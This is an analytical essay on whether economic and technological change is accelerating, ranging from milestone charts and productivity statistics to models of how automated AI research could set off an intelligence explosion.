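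Growth can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find. Roodman calls the contradiction between the two "more apparent than real", and Kremer's model shows why. If land's share of output is a third, technology that is 1% better supports 3% more people. If β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 3, the next 1% needs 3% more researchers. The larger population supplies just enough of them, so growth stays exponential. But people also build more tools and buildings as output grows, which could bring land's share down to about a tenth. A 1% improvement then supports about 10% more people, and growth accelerates. Nobody knows whether β was close to 3 in 5000 BC.

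The strongest recent challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They linked 45 years of patents to all American firms and found that the average number of patents per unit of R&D had risen. Firms with faster patent growth still had faster productivity growth, but the part of firms' growth not accounted for by patents had declined.

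Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives figures from a 2025 version of the study. It estimated that patents per dollar of R&D had risen by about 50% since 1977, but the data varied too much to be sure of any rise. "Breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, had tripled per dollar. Asterisk attributes slow productivity growth to markets becoming worse at rewarding good ideas. The most productive firms no longer gain customers from weaker ones as they once did, so a good invention can do little for national productivity.

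Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since companies can file more of them for legal reasons or split one invention into several. Poor markets can't easily explain Moore's law, because transistor density is a property of the chip itself. But the market explanation is plausible for crop yields and national productivity, which depend on whether people adopt an invention. Both sides agree that the economy gets less growth from each unit of research than it used to, but they disagree about whether the obstacle comes before or after the invention.

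EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* observes that a large number of AI researchers is just what the economy needs if the only problem is that each researcher yields less. But many of their ideas could go unused if the obstacle comes after invention.

### If machines could do research

The demographic transition broke the loop because extra output no longer led to extra people, and until recently only people could do research. If machines could do it too, more output could again lead to more researchers. Jones includes this among the forces that could speed up growth, and Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that automating research alone could be enough for explosive growth, even if people still had to produce the goods. Growth would accelerate only if the output from each improvement could fund more extra researchers than the next improvement required.

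## Whether the digital age is changing the world faster than earlier inventions did

Machines that do research would be the newest product of digital technology. The third premise is that digital technology was already continuing the old pattern of acceleration before anyone built such machines. Whether that is true depends on the measure. Lists of historical milestones show change accelerating sharply towards the present, figures on how quickly people adopt inventions show a real but narrower speed-up, and productivity statistics show hardly any.

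### Milestones that crowd towards the present

The American historian Henry Adams proposed a "law of acceleration" in a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904. He wrote that the power people got from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, once he allowed for better engines. That was fast, but steady doubling is exponential growth at a constant rate.

In a later essay Adams tried a bolder formula, in which the length of each phase of history is the square root of the length of the phase before it. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, would be followed by an electrical phase of about 17 years and a last phase of about four. Human thought would then reach its limit in 1921, or in about 2025 if the mechanical phase lasted a century longer. The formula makes no sense, because its results depend on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and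 the square root of 3,600 is 60, so counting in months gives an electrical phase of only 60 months, or five years.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil published the best-known modern version in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). On his chart, the horizontal axis shows the time since each milestone, and the vertical axis shows the time from that milestone to the next, according to *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, a page on the book's website. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. His milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, fall close to a straight line.

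The same line can appear where nothing has sped up. If one equally important event happened every year, someone listing the greatest events of all time would probably remember many recent ones and few old ones, and might pick events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each gap is 90% of the time between its earlier event and the present, so the points form a straight line on logarithmic axes.

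The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already asked in *Postscript Re* (2001) whether such trends came from an arbitrary selection of milestones. Kurzweil's chart also used dates collected by the physicist Theodore Modis, who became one of Kurzweil's critics. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis explains how he grouped 302 events from 15 timelines into 28 milestones. He acknowledges that only twelve of the timelines were independent, that one consisted of his own guesses, and that another was an assignment a biology professor had posted for a class.

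Modis also accepts that the problem of memory could by itself explain the whole pattern. For example, when an acquaintance told him that Facebook was as important as the internet, he wondered whether anyone would remember Facebook in a thousand years. Yet the newest milestone in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis 2026) consists of AI, big data and social media.

Many disagreements about dates are hard to see on a logarithmic axis because, as Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) observes, doubling or halving a value barely moves its point. Modis's dates run from 5 to more than 15 billion years ago, so a factor of two covers only about 3% of the axis. The chart barely shows the difference between his 2012 list, which puts the invention of farming 19,200 years ago, and his 2026 list, which puts it 10,070 years ago, together with the first cities.

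The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line on Kurzweil's chart and calculated that another major innovation should already have arrived. In an emailed reply published in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), Kurzweil said that extending a line on two logarithmic axes is invalid. He relied instead on exponential trends over linear time, in technologies whose physical limits he had studied. His answer is reasonable, but it makes the chart an illustration rather than evidence for a forecast.

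Even perfect dates would not measure the amount of change. Modis defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all milestones are equally important, which gives:

change = constant ÷ years until the next milestone

In the 2026 list, the milestone that contains nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor came 46 years before the internet. Farming and the first cities came 4,620 years before the wheel and writing. Under the formula, the transistor milestone therefore counts as about a hundred times as large a change as farming and cities combined, just because the gap after farming and cities was about a hundred times as long. Modis defends the assumption by arguing that every event on the list reshaped what came after it. That is a good reason to list an event, but it does not show how large the change was.

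### Forecasts from the milestone lists

Modis fitted two curves to his 28 milestones. The curves are similar for past milestones but predict very different dates for later ones. The exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and one every six days by 2022. On the other curve, change speeds up, peaks and then slows, and the next milestones come in 2033 and 2078.

Modis now dates the AI milestone to 2023, fourteen years later than the exponential curve predicted and ten years earlier than the slowing curve did. His new fit puts the peak of change at about the present, not in the mid-1990s as the old one did, and predicts another milestone around 2050.

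Modis's other forecasts give little reason to trust his prediction of a slowdown more than predictions of an intelligence explosion. In 2012 he expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at about a third of the population within ten years. By 2022 about two-thirds of the whole world's population was online.

Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, reanalyses the same 28 dates and shows that Kurzweil misdescribed his own chart. A straight line on two logarithmic axes means hyperbolic growth, not exponential growth. Korotayev's best fit is:

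milestones per year = 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year)

This curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation, against 28% for an exponential curve. On it, the rate of change goes to infinity in 2029, but Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion. He thinks the date more likely marks an inflection point, after which the pace of change will slow for a long time.

The close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because fading memory produces the same kind of pattern as the equation, in which each gap between milestones is about half the time left before 2029. Nearly all the information about that date comes from the last few milestones, because moving the date by a century makes no visible difference to the fit for a milestone as old as the Milky Way.

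Events since the internet, which Modis dates to 1995, provide a test of the equation. If the remaining time halves at each step, the next milestones should fall in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, but Modis counts only one. This shortfall is consistent with a slowdown, but also with the curve being a product of how people remember history, because they haven't yet had time to decide which events since 1995 were the major ones.

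Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, raise an objection similar to the one Ord makes about rounds of AI improvement. When they model milestones as separate steps rather than a continuous flow, the rate of new milestones never becomes infinite on a finite date. They also reject the comparison with von Foerster's population equation, because in his equation the number of people follows a hyperbola, whereas here only the rate of new milestones does.

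A better count would use records from the time. Bellina and colleagues examined American patents and found rapid exponential growth until about 1860, followed by slower exponential growth. The number of distinct technology codes in the patents grew linearly until 1980. Patents are a poor measure of importance, but if the pace of invention had been accelerating towards infinity, some sign of it should have appeared in these records.

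### How quickly people take up new technology

The time between an invention and its first use in a country is easier to study than the importance of an event. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. Records often don't show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of the later growth in its use.

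Technologies took an average of 45 years after their invention to reach a country, and newer ones took much less time. Steam and motor ships took more than a century to reach the average country, while personal computers and mobile phones took less than 20 years. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the trend because the data end in 2003. Engineers demonstrated the first handheld mobile phone in 1973, so the data could not show a lag of more than 30 years for mobile phones. Still, the difference is too large for this limit to explain all of it.

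First use can mean very little, though, since by that measure a country has adopted the telephone once a few ministries have one. In later work, Comin and the economist Martí Mestieri separated when a technology arrived from how intensively people then used it. Over two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they got new technology but fell further behind in how intensively they used it. New technology now reaches almost everywhere quickly, but many places still use little of it.

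People have started using AI faster than they did almost any earlier technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, about a tenth of the world's population. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but only about a third of American homes had electricity in 1920.

Comparing ChatGPT with electricity makes ChatGPT's adoption look more impressive than it was. Electricity companies had to build power stations, put up cables and wire each house, whereas ChatGPT's users already had phones and internet connections and only had to open a website. ChatGPT spread quickly partly because people had already spent decades building the networks it relies on.

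Counts of weekly users also include people who use a program only once a week. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, reports that 700 million users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. That is an average of about 26 messages per user, or fewer than four a day. Some people use ChatGPT for much of their work, but the average user consults it about as often as they might look something up.

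The figures for companies also need careful reading, because the survey question changed. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in producing goods or services in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from less than 4% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. The bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%.

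Most of that jump came from the wording. A bakery that used a chatbot to write a job advert could now answer yes, although AI had no part in making its bread. A graph that joins the old and new figures will show adoption almost doubling within weeks. Neither question distinguishes a firm where one employee tried a chatbot from one that has reorganised its work around AI.

Faster adoption matters for the third premise. Slow diffusion helped make British industrialization gradual, and if new inventions spread in three years instead of forty, their effects could arrive over a much shorter period. But how fast something spreads doesn't show how much it changes the world, since even a popular song can reach a billion people in a month.

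### Computers and the productivity statistics

If digital technology were transforming production, people should be producing much more per hour of work. In the United States, output per hour, or labour productivity, grew by about 2.8% a year between 1947 and 1973, but by only about 1.5% a year over the next two decades, even as companies bought enormous numbers of computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as Solow's paradox.

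In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David offered an explanation based on the electric motor. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners placed the machines wherever the shafts could reach, often over several floors, and had to keep the whole system turning even if only a few machines were in use.

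At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The big gains came when they put a separate motor on each machine. They could then build on a single floor, arrange machines in the order of the work and switch off any that were idle. The new layout often required a new building, and owners were reluctant to abandon old ones that still worked. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories around 1900 and about half by 1920. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, some 40 years after Edison's power station.

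David suggested that computers might follow the same course, and for a while they did. American labour productivity grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, as companies reorganised their work around computers and networks. But growth fell back to 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, whereas rapid growth after electrification lasted, with interruptions, for about half a century. So although the delay explains why the gains from computers came late, it doesn't explain why they faded so soon.

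The latest figures are better. US nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rate of 3.6% for the third quarter alone, but quarterly figures swing widely, according to Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity*. The average since the end of 2019, 2.2% a year, is more informative. Over almost seven years, that rate has made output per hour about 5% higher than the old rate of 1.5% would have.

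This is a recovery rather than a new era, since American productivity has grown by about 2.1% a year on average since 1947. AI can't be the whole cause, because the recent average starts three years before ChatGPT was released. *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a report in the Polish financial newspaper Parkiet, gives revised growth figures of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. So growth slowed a little while AI was spreading through companies, although a few years of data can't show much either way.

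The numbers are also less certain than they look. In March 2026, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its average for the period since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, mostly because it lowered its estimate of the hours people worked in 2024 and 2025, not because it found they had produced more. This 0.2-point revision matters because the whole improvement on the previous period is 0.7 percentage points.

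The slow decades need no special explanation under the additive model. But computers did not raise the yearly gain above its earlier level, so the model does not support the claim of acceleration.

### The case for 1870 to 1970

The economist Robert Gordon thinks the fastest change has already happened. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 transformed daily life in ways that could happen only once. For example, running water freed people from carrying it home, and later improvements to taps helped them much less. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner, but airliners are no faster now than in the 1960s. Gordon estimates that total factor productivity (TFP) grew by about 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970 and about a third as fast from 1970 to 2014.

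Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy and technology, puts the decisive period even earlier. In *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005), he argues that inventors laid most of the technical foundations of modern life between 1867 and 1914. Their work included electric power systems, the petrol engine and a way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air. Smil has estimated that about 40% of the world's people depend for their food on fertiliser made from this ammonia. It is hard to name a digital invention on which so many lives depend.

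The American household illustrates Gordon's point. The figures below are approximate, and those for 1870 are the least reliable. The last column uses the most recent statistics available.

| | 1870 | 1940 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Candles and oil lamps | Electric light in four-fifths of homes | Electric light in almost all homes |
| Water | Mostly from a well or pump | Running water in about 70% of homes | Running water in almost all homes |
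| Keeping food | Salt, smoke or a cool cellar | Mechanical refrigerator in over 40% of homes | Refrigerator and freezer |
| Travel | Foot, horse and train | About four cars for every five households | About two cars per household, and jet aircraft |
| News and conversation | Letters, newspapers and telegrams | Radio in over 80% of homes, telephone in over a third | Smartphone, internet and AI chatbots |
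| Life expectancy at birth | 40 to 45 years | 63 years | 79 years |
| Babies who die before age one | 1 in 6 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 180 |

Gordon cites an estimate that a housewife in North Carolina in 1886 walked 148 miles a year while carrying 35 tons of water. Her granddaughter, living in a town in 1940, could turn on a tap. A family from that town who moved into a 2026 house would know how to use the lights, bath, cooker and refrigerator. Phones and conversations with a computer would astonish them, but their day would change less than that of an 1870 family who moved into a modern house of 1940.

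This comparison tends to favour Gordon, because a house is where people wash, eat and keep warm, and inventors had largely solved those problems by 1940. An office, a laboratory or a newspaper would show far more change since then. The averages also make 1940 look too modern, since nearly half of American homes still lacked complete plumbing and many farms had no electricity. This is one reason Gordon extends his century to 1970. Even so, the early improvements helped people survive and spared them exhausting labour, and most people would value that above easier access to information.

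Gordon makes this point with a choice between two bundles of technology. In the first, people keep everything that existed in 2002, including laptops and running water, but lose every later invention. In the second, they keep the later inventions but give up running water and indoor toilets. Most people choose the first. The choice is a little unfair because it compares ten years of progress with something that cities took generations to build. It shows that plumbing is worth more than smartphones, but it doesn't show that life improved faster in any particular decade.

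### What the statistics leave out and what may come later

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who study the economics of digital technology, argue in *The Second Machine Age* (2014) that pessimists are judging the computer too early. They compare the growth of computing power to rice on a chessboard, with one grain on the first square and twice as many on each square after that. The first half of the board holds a large but imaginable amount of rice, and the second half holds over four billion times as much. They suggest that computing power had doubled enough times by about 2006 to enter the second half.

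The comparison explains why people might be surprised by sudden new abilities, and the AI systems of the past few years fit it. But it describes growth in computing power, which is only an input. If each doubling improves a company's work by the same small amount, exponential progress in chips produces only steady progress in what people get from them.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee also argue that national statistics leave out much of the benefit of digital technology. Output figures count what people pay, and most people pay nothing for a search engine or an online map. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues later asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various services for a year. The median answer was about $17,500 for search engines and $8,400 for email.

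These benefits are real, but statisticians missed a great deal in earlier periods too. An early course of penicillin might have saved a child's life but added only its price to national output. Unmeasured benefits could explain the productivity slowdown only if the share that statisticians missed had grown sharply. The economist Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that the slowdown since 2004 had left American output about $2.7 trillion a year lower than it would otherwise have been. Even the largest estimate of the unmeasured gains from the internet covered less than a third of that. Productivity also slowed in countries that used digital technology much less.

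The other reply, which Morris gives in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, is that the gains are delayed. Morris, whose index compares societies since the last ice age, accepts that growth in industrial economies appears to be slowing. But he thinks people are creating radically new technologies that have not yet raised growth but soon will "in a big way".

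He could be right, but unless supporters of this theory say how long the delay should last, it is consistent with both weak and strong productivity growth. Factory electrification took about 40 years. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, so by that standard computers have had long enough. Generative AI has been in wide use for only about four years, so its small effect on productivity statistics so far is much weaker evidence against it. Economists' forecasts of its effect on growth vary widely.

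Gordon's account is also about the United States, where most families had the inventions of his special century by 1970, unlike most families elsewhere. In 1980 about four in five Chinese people lived in the countryside, and few of their homes had a refrigerator or a flush toilet. Many of them have gone through roughly the same changes as Gordon's century in the 45 years since. World life expectancy was about 56 in 1970 and is about 73 now. The digital age has therefore been the fastest period of change in history for billions of people, though much of the change came from electricity, clean water, vaccines and fertiliser rather than computers.

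## How automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion

Digital technology has changed daily life without lastingly raising productivity growth. The case for a larger transition therefore depends on the fourth premise, that AI that does AI research could produce a further acceleration. Much of the debate is about the size of the returns to research effort. The central estimates suggest that fully automated research would keep speeding itself up, but these estimates are very uncertain, and people still direct most of the research.

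### Good's argument and the step it skips

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that people would not need to invent anything after the first such machine.

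Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose a machine with an ability of 100 designs one with an ability of 110. If each later gain is half the one before, abilities run 110, 115, 117.5 and never reach 120. Each machine is better than its designer, yet progress almost stops. Good gave a reason to expect better machines, but an explosion also requires the improvements to stay large enough or come quickly enough.

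The missing assumption, which the philosopher David Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, is that a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI researcher Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes when an AI uses its gains to improve itself further. In a "fizzle", each gain is so much harder to achieve than the last that AI makes little difference. In "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the world economy as one contributor among many. In an explosion, an AI rapidly rewrites its own software without waiting for new chip factories.

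Yudkowsky's argument for the explosion draws on human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to become drastically harder to make. But natural selection works very differently from an engineering team, and Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Researchers now have data on AI research itself, which is better evidence.

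### Copies of a program as a research workforce

Most of the recent models concern software alone. A company can put better software to work almost immediately, whereas better chips usually need years of manufacturing and construction. Researchers therefore hold the number of chips fixed in these models and ask whether AI could still speed up its own improvement.

Once a company has trained an AI system, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. AI systems write about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours, so that would match the daily work of about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. It assumes that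 an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than current systems, and that OpenAI would use all its chips for research instead of serving customers.

Better software makes this workforce larger. If a new version does the same work with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies. The number of researchers is then proportional to software efficiency, A, and the research equation from economics becomes:

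growth rate of A = constant × A^λ ÷ A^β = constant × A^(λ − β)

As before, λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. This is the hyperbolic equation with λ − β as the power B, so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β.

Economists usually express this condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort, or r:

r = λ ÷ β, so B = β × (r − 1)

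In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that AI already does all the research and frame the question in terms of r, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. If r is 2, doubling research doubles efficiency twice, and the same chips can then run four times as many AI researchers. If r is 0.5, the number of AI researchers grows by only about 41%, which is too little for research to double again as quickly.

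The equation describes a growing number of equally clever researchers, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### How soon the pace would rise tenfold

On a hyperbola, the time left before infinity is 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate). Once growth is ten times as fast, a tenth of the original wait remains, so nine-tenths of it has passed:

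years until the pace is ten times as fast = 0.9 ÷ (B × current growth rate)

Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so B is 0.39 and r is about 1.4. If software efficiency is doubling every 4.5 months, its continuous growth rate is about 1.85 a year, and the formula gives 15 months. Their figure of about 17 months is longer mainly because they assume the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, although progress would already be speeding up during it.

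The result is very sensitive to r. The table assumes a β of 1 and the same current growth rate.

| r | Time until the pace is ten times as fast | Total gain in software efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.9 years | 10 billion times |
| 1.2 | 2.4 years | 100,000 times |
| 1.4 | 1.2 years | about 300 times |
| 1.9 | 6 months | 13 times |

If r is exactly 1, the pace never changes. If r is 0.7, the pace halves in under two years.

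The last column matters because nobody knows how much more efficient AI software can become. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A further 300-fold gain is therefore not absurd. An r of 1.2 requires a 100,000-fold gain, which would go far beyond that record, and the software might reach its limits first. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because of such limits.

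### How good the estimates of r are

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated it from historical data for three areas of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last lies entirely above 1.

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) show how this uncertainty affects a forecast by fitting a probability curve to the 0.73 to 2.09 interval. They get a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the equation reaches infinity in a median of about 17 months, with a 15% chance of taking more than five years and a 7% chance of taking more than ten. The long waits come from values of r only slightly above 1. They offer these numbers as illustrations because they have no independent evidence that the interval is right.

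The estimates could easily be too high. AI companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more computing power. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, performs much better than older designs when trained with a lot of computing power, but only slightly better otherwise. If the number of chips stopped growing, some new ideas would help little.

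The λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers produces 2.6 times as many improvements, whereas economists normally expect less than twice as many. Growing computing power could explain the excess. A new estimate with a lower λ would probably have a lower β too. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and progress would very slowly fade. If β fell enough to keep r at about 1.4, the pace would still rise tenfold, but in 21 months instead of 15.

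Other problems could make estimates of r too low. Most count improvements in a model's initial training but leave out later training and the tools the model uses. A more capable system may also have ideas that no number of weaker systems would have. The number of researchers is a rough guess, because Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each area. r is probably more likely to be above 1 than below it, but three historical estimates with such wide intervals can't support much confidence.

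### Computing power for experiments

The 17-month forecast also assumes that researchers never run short of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its R&D computing power in 2024 on experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model, and only about 10% on final training runs.

If a company with 2,000 researchers replaced them with 2 million automated ones and kept the same chips for experiments, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power for testing ideas. The extra researchers could choose experiments more carefully and notice mistakes sooner, but they couldn't run a thousand times as many.

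How much this matters depends on whether small experiments can show what works in large models. Suppose a useful test always needs 1% of the computing power of a full training run. More efficient software would reduce the computing power needed for both, but the test would still need 1% as much as the full run. The limited evidence suggests that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. But researchers already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might find better ways to do this. Nobody has the data to settle the question, and this is the most serious gap in the forecast because a shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration even if r is well above 1.

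### Data

Internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, companies have reduced this problem by letting a model make many attempts and training it on the ones that pass an automatic check.

AI research partly suits this method because a program can change some training code, run it and measure whether the model improves. Many other subjects don't suit it. For example, if a model proposes a drug, researchers have to test it in the laboratory and in patients, which takes time, and the results can be hard to interpret. The loop could therefore speed up AI research while progress in subjects such as biology remains much slower.

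### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks and AI can do nine weeks of the work. Even if AI did its part instantly, people would still need a week for theirs, so the project could be at most ten times as fast, no matter how many copies of the AI were running.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit within the software. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one, it can cut the total cost by at most half. AI may be better at improvements that are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, than at finding a new design for a whole model. In that case, growth would speed up only until further gains on the easy part made little difference.

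Current AI systems are much better at some research tasks than others. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in a company test, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Another automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

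*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models these limits. The standard equation treats researchers as interchangeable, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that all have to be done. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per chip on those tasks.

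In this model, an explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still do limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks. AI never does quite all of the research in the model, but progress can still explode if the human share shrinks quickly enough.

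Capability and efficiency each have their own version of r, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that sample each input from its range of uncertainty. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. No explosions occur in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but they occur in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

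The 49% is probably too high for the real world, because the model leaves out computing power for experiments and training. The capability figure also relies on METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can usually complete, and length is only one reason a task may be hard to automate. Deciding which research direction to pursue could take a person ten minutes and still be hard for AI. However, in the model, a few hard-to-automate tasks prevent an explosion only if AI takes them over too slowly. This answers the common objection that a few such tasks would be enough to prevent one.

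### Training runs and other delays

A frontier training run can take three months or more, and a new idea may not help the automated researchers until a run that uses it has finished. The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, shows how much a delay can matter. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction took two minutes to double because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. Yudkowsky notes that without the late neutrons, the same ratio would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second.

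Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to the equation for automated research. Like Ord's minimum length for each round, the delay rules out a singularity, but progress can still be extraordinarily fast. With a three-month delay, the number of doublings achieved so far eventually doubles every 6.4 months if r is about 1.4, or every 22 months if r is 1.1. In the faster case, software that had doubled 10 times would have doubled 20 times about six months later, and 40 times about six months after that.

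Even with this delay, an intelligence explosion in the looser sense could happen. The delay might also shrink. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that speed up the training of their successors, and companies can often improve an existing model without training a new one.

Companies could also deliberately slow the process by giving some automated researchers other work, such as safety research. In Li and colleagues' version of the model without delays, permanently moving half of them would make the model take about 2.6 times as long to reach infinity. To turn the explosion into ordinary exponential growth, a company would have to move more of them as software improved, with 47% moved when the software was ten times as good as at the start and 85% when it was a thousand times as good. Competing companies would have a strong incentive to move fewer.

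### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Estimates of r describe a future in which AI does most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the AI that companies already have could keep research accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests.

They conclude that acceleration would sustain itself if one more point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. The calculation has three steps:

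1. Software efficiency triples each year, and so does the total effort that companies put into research. Doubling research effort therefore brings about one doubling of efficiency.
2. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. If each point makes research 15% more productive, 4.5 points roughly double research productivity, which is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take as long as the last.

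Anything above 15% makes each doubling quicker than the one before.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A rate of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

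The fourfold figure is doubtful. Engineers reported it in a survey about Mythos Preview, but the 16 points come from a different model. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain spread over the 16 points would be about 4% per point. Research also depends on more than people's work, so it speeds up by less than the engineers do.

But the 15% threshold is no more certain than the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and everything else is unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and present AI would already pass it. If research effort were growing fivefold each year instead of threefold, the threshold would rise to about 23%. The rate of efficiency improvement is also the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's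 simulations. Knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

Nine percent is also an average over more than a year. A point gained today may help research much more than a point gained in early 2025, when the models could not work alone for long. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

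The fourth premise is plausible because the mechanism is clear and the central estimates are high enough for it to work once AI research is fully automated. But the evidence doesn't show that the process has begun, and the answer to one unresolved question about experiments could mean that it never does.

### What the companies' own figures measure

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures on how much research its AI does. The share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The share of approved code that AI wrote rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026.

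OpenAI reports similar growth. In July 2026, it reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. By mid-August, its coding agents were working 3.1 days for every day an employee worked, according to Li and colleagues.

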